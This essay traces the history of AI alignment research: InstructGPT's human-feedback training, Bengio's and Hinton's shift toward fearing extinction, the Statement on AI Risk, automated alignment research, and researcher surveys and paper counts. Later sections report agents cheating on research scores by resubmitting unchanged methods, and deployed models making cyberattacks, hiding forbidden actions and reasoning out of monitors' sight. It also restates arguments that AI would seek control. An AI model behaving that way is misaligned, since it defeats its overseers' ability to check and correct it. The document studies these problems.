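Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, called GPT-3's training objective "misaligned" and set out to correct it with the method that had taught a simulated robot to do backflips in 2017. They hired about 40 contractors and worked in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, many of them from OpenAI's customers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate the answers. This used about 13,000 prompts.
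2. Contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict which answer they would prefer. A ranking of four answers settles 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 comparisons at once. This used about 33,000 prompts.
3. Reinforcement learning trained the language model to write answers that the reward model scored highly, using about 31,000 prompts.

The researchers called the result InstructGPT. Contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which was about 135 times larger. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent if GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. On tasks where answers should have used only the text in the prompt, InstructGPT's contained invented information 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. These contractors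 worked for OpenAI, which had trained the model on their preferences, but contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

The extra training was cheap. It took 64.9 petaflop/s-days, a unit of computing work, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3 itself:

64.9 / 3,640 ≈ 1.8 per cent.

Ouyang and colleagues concluded that aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones, at least for the tasks OpenAI's customers had. A company could accept that argument on financial grounds, without any opinion about extinction. On 27 January 2022, OpenAI announced in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* that InstructGPT had become the default for customers, the first time the company had applied its alignment research to a product.

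One obstacle was what researchers call an alignment tax, the ability a model loses when it is trained to behave better. InstructGPT at first did worse than GPT-3 on some standard language tests, but mixing a little of GPT-3's original training data into the third step of training removed most of the loss. OpenAI wanted to keep the loss small because companies are less likely to adopt a safety technique that makes their product worse.

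The training also had side effects that the researchers of 2016 would have recognised. When a user asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, the model produced a paragraph about how many unpredictable factors were involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this happened partly because they had told contractors to reward humility, and the reward model had apparently learned to reward hedging.

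InstructGPT was aligned in a much narrower sense than Bostrom or MIRI had in mind. In most cases it did what the user asked even when that could cause harm, and when told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3. It was trained on the judgements of a few dozen contractors, who agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their work did not directly address problems that would arise only with superhuman systems. This narrower focus gave them clear evidence of what worked, which they contrasted with the "rather abstract" history of alignment research. Their examples included MIRI's corrigibility paper and DeepMind's gridworlds.

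### Why other researchers joined in

Krueger, who became a professor shortly after this surge of interest began, says other researchers took up alignment because it was useful for language models. He had always found it odd that so few took it up out of curiosity, since it offered the kind of foundational puzzle scientists usually enjoy. He says students took it up first, and their professors told them they were wasting their time, as he had heard professors say about deep learning years earlier. Within a few years, he says, nearly everyone in machine learning accepted alignment as a core technical problem, though most still did not think it threatened human existence.

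He is judging other people's motives and thinks the methods they adopted did little to make AI trustworthy, so he may be inclined to see their interest as shallow. But the companies' publications mostly fit his account. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and considered what a company stood to gain from each kind of work.

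| Area | Share of papers | Likely benefit to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 39% | Much more helpful products, quickly |
| Interpretability | 24% | Indirect, through better understanding of its models and appeal to recruits |
| Robustness | 13% | Products that customers can use where mistakes are costly |
| Safety evaluations | 11% | Evidence to show regulators and the public |
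| Tendencies to seek power | 4% | Small, with a risk of making products less useful |
| Interactions among several AI systems | 0% | Small |

Interpretability is the exception, because it attracted more work than its modest commercial value would suggest. Anthropic produced most of those papers, and Delaney and colleagues think the company's history and values may be the reason. The count also leaves out unpublished research. Companies have a motive not to publish commercially valuable results, so the true share of such work may be higher.

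Krueger's explanation fits the researchers who adopted the method better than those who developed it. Leike, Paul Christiano and John Schulman, who co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, had all worked on safety before OpenAI had a language model to sell. The paper says the aim was "general and scalable methods that work for future AI systems".

Even without safety researchers, other people would probably have met the commercial need for models that follow instructions. Researchers had already used human feedback in translation and dialogue systems. FLAN and T0 taught language models to follow instructions by training them on collections of standard language tasks, with no human rankings. Ouyang and colleagues trained their own versions of both and compared them and InstructGPT with a baseline, GPT-3 fine-tuned only on human-written demonstrations. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the baseline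 73 per cent of the time, FLAN 30 per cent and T0 27 per cent. The test favoured InstructGPT because the prompts, like InstructGPT's training data, came from OpenAI's customers. Although FLAN and T0 did worse, they showed that another method existed, and companies with money at stake would have improved it.

### Bengio and Hinton change their minds

Researchers could work on alignment for years without coming to fear extinction. Krueger noticed this fear spreading in 2021 and more strongly in 2022, mostly before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Professors at least as experienced as he was began asking him what they should do. He attributes the change to how well language models were working.

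The most prominent converts followed in 2023. Yoshua Bengio had argued with Krueger about the danger in 2015, and in 2019 he read Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* before publication. He writes in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he understood the argument intellectually but carried on with his research as before. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away and would probably work quite differently from existing systems, which would make it hard to design safety mechanisms for it. Karnofsky had much the same reservation about tractability until 2016.

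When ChatGPT appeared, Bengio first looked for its failures, and he found some. Within a month or two, he was increasingly impressed by how well it worked. Its successor, GPT-4, made visible progress on deliberate reasoning, the ability he had considered missing. He thought this had probably required no new design principle. He changed his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence. Time reports that adjusting to this took him all winter and much of the spring.

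Bengio then read more about AI safety and became more alarmed, partly because he concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. This differs from the problems-first explanation, in which the danger becomes credible once researchers can make progress on it.

Geoffrey Hinton had also played down the danger in the 2010s. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2023), he said he had "suddenly switched" his views about whether AI would become more intelligent than people, and now thought this was very close. He had just left Google, partly because of his age and partly to speak freely. According to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, he changed his mind because he thought GPT-4 was beginning to show common sense, and that such models knew perhaps a thousand times as much as any person despite having far fewer connections than a brain. He also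 noted that many copies of a model could run at once and immediately share what each learned.

An invented example shows why the copying impressed him. Suppose that one copy learns something by changing a billion of its values, each of which takes 16 bits to write down. Human speech carries about 39 bits a second, according to Bengio, who credits Hinton with explaining the argument well. Reading those values aloud would take

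16,000,000,000 / 39 ≈ 410 million seconds,

or about 13 years. A computer link that carries 10 billion bits a second would need 1.6 seconds. People do not teach each other by dictating the state of their brains, so the comparison is loose, but it explains why Hinton stopped thinking of the brain as the better machine.

Hinton's account of the danger was old. He said that a system able to set its own intermediate goals would soon find that getting more control helps with almost everything else. Omohundro had made this argument about his chess robot sixteen years earlier, and his audience had shouted at him. In *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (Rothman, 2023), Hinton says the research question is how to stop AI systems from ever wanting control, and that "nobody knows the answer".

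### The Statement on AI Risk

In March 2023, more than 1,000 people, including Bengio, signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that Krueger had initiated. It says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories that day, including Hinton and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

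The 2015 open letter did not use the word "extinction", so its signatures were poor evidence of belief in AI risk. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* was mainly about extinction, which makes its signatures better evidence. Its signatories include Eric Horvitz, who had chaired the sceptical AAAI panel of 2009, and Ian Goodfellow and Wojciech Zaremba, who had worked on adversarial examples for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. A signature still does not show how likely the signatory thinks extinction is, and the heads of AI companies may also have had commercial reasons to describe their products as immensely powerful.

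The organisers said they wanted to make it easier for people to voice a worry they already had, by showing them how many colleagues shared it. Krueger thought this was necessary because researchers still raised the subject by dropping hints to see how others would react.

Politicians responded quickly. A few months earlier, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9*, the White House press secretary had laughed at a question about extinction. Now the administration's new research strategy called for work on existential risk, and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said his government was "looking very carefully" at the Statement. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) questioned whether extinction was among the world's most urgent problems, but they called 2023 the year the subject "went mainstream" and accepted that recent progress had perhaps made a rogue AI more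 likely.

### What did the work this time?

Bengio and Hinton both said they changed their minds because of what new models could do. Neither mentioned a safety experiment. Warnings from public figures can't explain Bengio's change either, since he had known about those from Bostrom, Musk and Russell for years.

But capability alone was not enough to persuade researchers. Bengio wrote his essay partly because equally rational colleagues had seen the same models and still disagreed with him. He and Hinton explained their worries using arguments that Omohundro, Bostrom and Russell had already made. Both men also gave these accounts soon after changing their minds, and people are not always good at identifying what persuaded them.

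Tractable research did contribute indirectly. Training with human feedback, which people developed partly out of concern about AI risk, helped make the risk visible by making the technology easier to use. OpenAI described it as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users struggled to reach, and ChatGPT came out of the same line of work. Without it, the model Bengio used in the winter of 2022 might have answered his questions with more questions, and he would probably have taken longer to be impressed.

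The two men's fame mattered most after they had changed their minds. A junior researcher who feared extinction could point to Hinton, and a minister could cite the Statement without assessing the argument. So AI's growing capability did most to change researchers' beliefs, the usefulness of alignment work did most to increase the amount of research, and public figures made those beliefs easier to express.

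### Choosing problems that give an answer

By 2025 Karnofsky had left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic and no longer had his old reservation about tractability. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded that July, he listed 39 projects he wanted people to take up. According to the programme's introduction, AI safety work had for years meant theorising about alignment or trying to persuade others to care, but there were now plenty of "shovel-ready" projects, and researchers could tell whether they had solved a problem. One example was deliberately training a model to deceive and then testing methods of catching it.

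Brian Christian had used the same phrase, "shovel-ready", about the problems of 2016. If he and Karnofsky are both right, the problems that were ready in 2016 were the ones that resembled ordinary machine learning, and those closer to catastrophe became ready only once models could deceive people. Karnofsky's enthusiasm should be discounted somewhat, because he was encouraging people to apply for jobs in a field where his employer was hiring. He also had a large financial stake in Anthropic through his wife, Daniela Amodei, its co-founder and president.

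An Anthropic experiment from August 2026 shows how much easier research becomes when success can be scored. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. They chose these problems partly because public tests for them already existed, which is not the case for scalable oversight, where people struggle to judge whether an answer is good.

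Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one processor, saw its score and began again. On each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new result − old result) / (1 − old result).

A model that rose from 0.4 to 0.7 would score 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of several such scores, which drops sharply if any one score is low. A method that scored 0.5 on one test and 0.02 on another would have an ordinary average of 0.26 but a geometric mean of √(0.5 × 0.02) = 0.1.

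For all ten problems, the agents' top method also improved results on a test they had never seen. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because the human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so benefited partly from luck. The monitors caught cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs. Some agents, for example, resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

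Research taste is the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing before anyone knows the results. Two studies of AI systems doing research in general found weaknesses in their taste. *rTaste* (2026) found that agents were better at devising experiments than at judging the ones they had proposed. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with what researchers went on to publish. The models identified the topics researchers were working on but seldom the specific approaches, and expert reviewers marked their ideas down most on the chance of success.

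Cheap automated research will therefore probably speed up work more on problems that already have a good test than on those that don't, which would strengthen a bias the field has had since 2016. Chen and colleagues give a safety reason for accepting this bias: an agent's mistakes are more likely to go unnoticed on problems where people have to rely on their own judgement.

Interpretability has moved in the same direction. On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks to problems on which it could measure progress. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported a similar change at Anthropic, where Olah had hoped to understand everything a network does. Anthropic's team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

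Lindsey gives urgency more weight than ease. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who monitor them by reading their output may miss problems. Models had also misbehaved in ways that needed explaining. The team's choice reflects urgency as much as tractability, and both favour short projects here.

### Evidence that was missing in 2016

The misbehaviour Lindsey mentions includes cyberattacks on real people and systems, and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists a report of 9 October 2026 on unintended actions by its model Claude during tests and internal use. When Etzioni said "Show me the evidence" in response to *Superintelligence*, nobody could point to behaviour like this. Two years later, the best illustration was a video-game boat going round in circles. As recently as September 2024, Delaney and colleagues found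 few real-world examples of AI systems seeking power.

The new incidents show that systems in use sometimes work against restrictions and conceal that they are doing so. Researchers can now examine particular cases instead of debating whether such behaviour is possible. The incidents do not prove Bostrom's argument, which concerned machines able to defeat all human opposition.

### Popular and still suspect

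Academics have become keen on AI safety but do not fully trust the people who started the field. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, published in December 2025. By then, applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with mentors, had risen about twentyfold in three years. But Saphra also compares academics' long-standing suspicion of the field to the way people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". A decade ago, Krueger had the impression that strangers at conferences saw him the same way.

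Some of the suspicion now comes from specialists in language processing, who complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore academic conferences and rediscover known methods. Money is still a reason for suspicion too. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving, has spent more than $205 million since January 2024 on groups concerned with advanced AI, and it is also the main funder of Transformer. Saphra and a co-author joked in 2024 that free pizza, students' need for advisers and funders' need for people to fund gave everyone a reason to work on interpretability.

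### Looking back at the 2010s

The years after 2020 can help test the claim that workable problems made the danger credible, though they cannot show how a research field starts, because this one already had people, money and a method. Bengio had six years to read *Concrete Problems* and the experiments that followed it. He thought it was good that some people studied safety, but he still regarded catastrophe as far off. Tractable research had made him respect the subject without persuading him of the risk.

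Public argument had also had only a modest effect on Bengio, who went from calling the worry nonsense in 2015 to thinking in 2022 that a few people should look into it. This makes it more likely that *Superintelligence* owed part of its success to the progress in deep learning just before it. But the people whose decisions mattered most in 2015 were donors such as Musk and Karnofsky, who acted when AI systems were far weaker, so what convinced a pioneer of deep learning in 2023 is a poor guide to what convinced them.

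Commercial demand is the hardest part of this period to use as evidence about the 2010s. In 2016 companies already had good reason to fix speech recognisers that failed on unfamiliar accents, and they could do so without hiring anyone who worried about extinction or calling the work "alignment". But when OpenAI later needed a language model that followed instructions, some of the people with a suitable method worked there because they had worried about this risk for years.

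## 2015 to 2026: what surveys and publication counts show

Krueger, Bengio and Amodei have each described how their colleagues felt about AI safety, but each knew only some of those colleagues and was involved in the events. Surveys also reach researchers who weren't involved. A large survey of machine-learning researchers happened to be under way when *Concrete Problems* came out.

### Before the paper could have had an effect

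*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey sent to 1,634 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2015. Between 3 May and 28 June 2016, 352 replied, a response rate of 21 per cent. *Concrete Problems* appeared on 21 June, so it could have influenced only the answers from the last week.

Some respondents read a short argument by Stuart Russell. It combined the difficulty of specifying human values with Omohundro's point that AI systems will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. Russell added that if an objective depends on only some of the things a system controls, the system will often push the rest to extremes. For example, suppose a program that schedules a city's deliveries is scored only on speed and fuel. If lorries move fastest at three in the morning, the program will send them all then, because noise isn't part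 of the score.

Seventy per cent of respondents thought Russell had pointed to at least a moderately important problem. Nearly all of these answers came before anyone had given them a list of experiments, which counts against the claim that concrete problems made the danger credible. But 63 per cent thought the problem was less valuable to work on at the time than other problems in AI, and about 8 per cent thought it was more valuable.

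### Important, but not worth working on

A shortage of tractable problems would explain this combination, because a researcher who accepted Russell's argument but had no experiment to run would have given these two answers.

A researcher who thought advanced AI was a long way off might also put off work on Russell's problem for decades, even while considering it real and solvable. There is direct evidence that many researchers did think advanced AI was that distant. Grace and colleagues combined their survey respondents' forecasts and found a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061, 45 years after the survey. The survey also asked what outsiders who worried about AI most often misunderstood. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports that 74 people described a misunderstanding. The most common answer, from 13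 of them, was that people underestimate how far away human-level AI is at the current rate of progress. Only two said that people overestimate the distance.

Another possible explanation is that the apparent conflict between importance and value depends mostly on how generously one reads "moderately important". In 2016, 30 per cent of respondents said Russell's problem was unreal or unimportant, and another 31 per cent called it only moderately important. The total, 61 per cent, is close to the 63 per cent who thought it less valuable to work on than other problems. These need not be the same people, but anyone who considers a problem moderately important could reasonably rank it below the average problem in the field. When the survey was repeated in 2022, the two figures were again close, at 42 and 40 per cent.

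The ratings of importance are also not entirely separate from tractability. The LessWrong post *ai impacts survey december 2023 edition* quotes a maxim that a problem is important when "you have a reasonable attack" on it, whatever its consequences. Respondents who thought this way would have given Russell's problem a lower importance rating for being intractable, before they reached the question about its value.

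For these reasons, the 2016 answers are weak evidence that workable problems were scarce. Changes in the answers over time are more informative.

### Three later surveys

The 2016 survey was a collaboration with AI Impacts, a research group that held one of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants. AI Impacts repeated it with almost identical questions in the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a third round from October 2023. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of similar respondents from autumn 2019, with some of the questions changed. A dash in the table marks a question with no directly comparable figure.

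| | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies (response rate) | 352 (21%) | 524 (17%) | 738 (17%) | 2,778 (15%) |
| Conferences and journals covered | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Russell's problem is very important or among the most important | 39% | – | 58% | 54% |
| It is harder than other problems in AI | 33% | – | 57% | 57% |
| Society should give AI safety research more priority | 47% | 68% | 69% | 70% |
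| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction | 5% | – | 5% | 5% |
| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of outdoing people at every task | 2061 | – | 2060 | 2047 |

The share of respondents who thought the problem at least moderately important rose from 70 per cent in 2016 to 82 per cent in 2022. It was 86 per cent in 2023, according to *polls and surveys*, a summary by the campaign group PauseAI.

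### When did support for safety research grow?

The share of respondents who wanted more priority for safety research rose from 47 per cent in 2016 to 68 per cent in 2019, the largest change in the table. This rise would be good evidence for the problems-first explanation, because adversarial examples, interpretability and learning from human feedback took hold as research topics in those years, before language models became useful products.

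The definition of safety research also changed. The 2016 survey described it as "primarily aimed at minimizing potential risks of AI systems" and included research on long-term existential risks as an example. The 2019 survey described it as "making AI systems more robust, more trustworthy", and better at doing what their operators intend, which hardly anyone in machine learning opposes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the new definition may account for the difference.

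The 2022 survey went back to the old definition and got 69 per cent, so the rise was real and had happened by that summer, some months before ChatGPT. Its timing is less certain. In 2023, Grace and colleagues gave some respondents the old definition and others a version with an extra example, about reducing bias in AI models, and the two groups' answers did not differ significantly. This is weak evidence that people were responding to the general idea of safety research and not to the details, which would make the 2019 figure more believable, though adding an example is a much smaller change than using a new definition.

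Respondents were asked whether safety research should have more priority than it had at the time, so the same answer meant different things in different years. In 2016, someone who said yes wanted more than the work of a small group. By 2023, the field had regular workshops and teams at every leading company, and someone who said yes wanted more than that. Support therefore probably grew by more than the percentages show.

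The people answering had changed as well. In 2022, AI Impacts invited about 4,271 researchers, roughly half of those who had published at the two conferences the year before. The whole group was therefore about five times as large as in 2016:

2 × 4,271 / 1,634 ≈ 5.2.

Most researchers eligible for the 2022 survey can't have been among the 2015 authors, so much of the rise may have come from newcomers rather than from people changing their minds. This would fit Krueger's recollection that students took up alignment before their professors did. The wider sample in 2023 is less of a concern, because authors from the two original conferences had very similar opinions to the other respondents.

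### A problem that came to look harder

Between 2016 and 2022, as researchers came to take AI safety's central problem more seriously, the share who thought it harder than other problems in AI rose from 33 to 57 per cent, and the share who thought it easier fell from 26 to 14 per cent. One might expect the opposite if tractability had given AI safety its standing.

This fits poorly with the problems-first explanation but doesn't refute it. A hard problem can still be tractable, and people who start working on a problem tend to discover why it is hard. Russell's argument concerns highly advanced AI, so a respondent could have been impressed by experiments on existing systems and still found the full problem daunting. None of the surveys included a question about whether a competent researcher could make progress on it.

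The closest the surveys came was a question about the value of working on the problem now. Although researchers came to think the problem was harder, they also came to see work on it as more valuable, as the problems-first explanation predicts. The share who considered it less valuable than work on other problems fell from 63 per cent in 2016 to 40 per cent in 2022, while the share who considered it more valuable rose from 8 to 27 per cent.

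The forecasts suggest that this was not simply because advanced AI had come to seem closer. Between 2016 and 2022, the date by which respondents gave it a 50 per cent chance hardly moved, from 2061 to 2060. The wait had shortened from 45 years to about 37, but few people would take up a problem because of that difference. The date for a 10 per cent chance moved later, from 2025 to 2029. Between 2022 and 2023, the 50 per cent date moved 13 years earlier, but support for safety research rose by only one point and the share calling Russell's problem very important fell slightly.

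Attitudes to the problem thus changed most while forecasts were steady, and barely changed when forecasts moved. This weakens the idea that researchers held back in 2016 mainly because advanced AI seemed far off. Tractable research may have caused the change, but so may anything else that happened in those six years, including growing funding, new colleagues and GPT-3.

However, these forecasts can change a lot with the wording of the question. In 2016, respondents who were asked when machines could do every occupation gave a combined answer of 2138, compared with 2061 for a nearly equivalent question. Researchers' sense of how far off advanced AI is may be too vague for small changes in it to mean much.

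### The risk estimate that did not move

In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. (The figure for a similar question in the 2019 survey was 2 per cent.) If research on concrete problems had made catastrophe more credible, this number should have risen after 2016.

A median can hide changes in opinion, especially when people who want to express a small chance choose round numbers such as 5. But the average answer also shows no sign of growing alarm, since it fell from 14 per cent in 2022 to 9 per cent in 2023. Support for research did grow. Researchers seem to have become much more willing to see people work on the danger without coming to think it more likely.

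Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the 2023 survey and regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that it "emphasizes baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying how extinction would come about. He is right that the questions on extinction describe no mechanism. The question about Russell's argument does, so it is better evidence of what researchers accepted.

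The surveys also came from within the movement they were measuring. Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and Bostrom's institute supported the 2016 survey. Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote it, joined Russell that November in defending concern about AI risk against Etzioni. People worried about AI risk might also have been more willing to reply. Katja Grace, who has led all the AI Impacts surveys, responds in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitations didn't mention risk, and that about 95 per cent of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end, so few people can have left in disgust. Respondents who had given the subject little or no thought also gave a median of 5 per cent for the chance of human extinction or something similar. This is a good defence of the median, but a weaker defence of the results on safety research, which a moderate surplus of sympathetic respondents could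 shift by several points, although that surplus would have to grow over time to create a rising trend.

### Concern without urgency

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind such answers. Before reading any arguments on the subject, 77 per cent of the 111 respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet 42 per cent agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was too far away to be worth worrying about. The survey defined AGI as AI better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists.

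If everyone answered both questions, at least

77 + 42 − 100 = 19 per cent

must have agreed with both statements. These people thought their profession should concern itself with a danger that they also thought was not worth worrying about. Krueger had met the same attitude at conferences around 2016.

Field found two clusters of opinion. The first group saw future AI as a tool without goals of its own, which its owners could always switch off. The second expected it to be an agent that would develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Karnofsky had argued with MIRI over nearly the same distinction in 2012. The first group knew less about AI safety research. That may be why they were unconcerned, but it is just as likely that unconcerned people don't read about it.

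Most respondents did not know the field's vocabulary. Fifty-eight per cent had never heard of scalable oversight, one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems*, or had heard only the name. The figure for instrumental convergence, which is central to Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument, was 63 per cent. Most of these researchers knew neither the technical agenda nor the philosophy in any detail, and many must therefore have formed their opinions from something else, perhaps the news or the behaviour of the systems they used.

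Field's survey can't be compared with the others to identify a trend because its sample is too small and mixed. Only 10 per cent of the 1,090 people invited took part. The respondents included doctoral students, some of Field's LinkedIn contacts and safety researchers from a fellowship in Cambridge. The researchers from the fellowship made up most of the 9 per cent of respondents who worked on safety.

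### What the paper counts counted

Surveys measure opinion, so the most direct evidence of research output is the number of papers. In the two main counts, Juric and colleagues found strong growth from 2015, and *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) found it from 2016. But both defined AI safety very broadly.

Juric and colleagues searched three databases for papers from 1985 to 2019, using separate search terms for each topic. A paper counted towards explainability if its record contained "explainable" along with "machine learning", "AI" or "artificial intelligence". Interpretability and explainable AI together contributed most of the growth. The researchers thought near-term uses in fields such as transport, medicine and robotics were the main reason the growing topics grew. The journal with the most technical papers was *Expert Systems with Applications*, and 929 papers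 had "fuzzy systems" as a keyword. Few of their authors were probably thinking about Bostrom or *Concrete Problems*.

Reward hacking and interruptibility (whether people can safely stop a system), which Juric and colleagues considered more long-term topics, still received little attention in 2019. Papers that discussed superintelligence and risk were counted under AI ethics, not technical safety, so the graph of technical papers leaves out some of the work closest to the field's origins.

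Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh were stricter. They kept only the 383 of 2,783 papers that focused on AI, gave the need for safe AI as a motive and had lessons beyond a single application. The largest group was about noise and outliers, such as keeping a classifier accurate when some of its training labels are wrong. The smallest was about undesirable behaviour, and included papers on corrigibility and on agents that tamper with their own rewards, as well as the few on existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh assume that the spread of deep learning partly explains the growth.

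They conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of ordinary safety engineering, and that people should stop treating it as mainly about existential risk. Their count partly supports this, but their method also favoured it. They searched for words beginning with "robust", which brings in a lot of ordinary statistics, and concentrated on peer-reviewed work. Much of the writing on AI risk appears in preprints and on web forums, and Juric and colleagues note that MIRI had decided not to publish most of its research.

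### How the answer depends on the definition

An invented example shows how much the definition matters. Suppose researchers published 500 papers on all these topics in 2015 and 3,000 in 2019, and that the number motivated by AI risk rose from 10 to 100. The whole field grew sixfold and AI risk research grew tenfold, but AI risk research supplied only 90 of the 2,500 additional papers, or 3.6 per cent. It would be true both that AI risk research grew faster than the field as a whole and that it accounted for very little of that growth.

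On the broad definition, deep learning best explains the growth. It produced many opaque systems that people wanted to use, and the growth began before *Concrete Problems* could have affected it. The narrow definition only counts papers motivated by an existing worry about AI risk, so using it partly assumes the attention-first explanation.

The mix of topics is a fairer test of whether *Concrete Problems* drove the growth. If it did, research on its five problems should have grown most, especially on reward hacking, where its proposed experiments were most original. Instead, the leading topic was interpretability, which wasn't one of the five, and reward hacking remained small three years later. The evidence is incomplete, because Juric and colleagues didn't search for side effects or scalable oversight, and a paper on learning from human feedback might not contain any of the phrases they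 searched for. Still, *Concrete Problems* seems unlikely to have been the main cause of the broad rise.

Even with perfect yearly figures, the timing of the rise couldn't establish its cause. A jump in 2017, for example, might be due to *Concrete Problems*, to the first results from the 2015 grants, or to the US military's call for explainable AI in August 2016. The available figures are more useful for showing what had already risen by June 2016.

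| Measure | What the figures show | Risen by June 2016? |
|---|---|---|
| Press coverage | Share of *New York Times* articles on AI that feared loss of control had more than tripled since the 1980s | Yes |
| Grants | One competition awarded about $7 million in July 2015 | Yes |
| Acceptance of Russell's problem as at least moderately important | 70% in May–June 2016 | Already high |
| Papers, broadly counted | Growth from 2015 or 2016 | Just beginning |
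| Wish to give safety research more priority | 47% in 2016, 69% in 2022 | Mostly later |
| Papers on reward hacking | Still few in 2019 | No |

Grants came before most of the papers, but they can't have started the broad growth either. The Future of Life Institute funded 37 teams in 2015, too late for most of them to publish results that year. If each team had then written two papers a year, those 74 papers would have been a small share of the thousands on explainable AI and robust classifiers, though they might have been most of the new work in the much smaller literature on AI risk.
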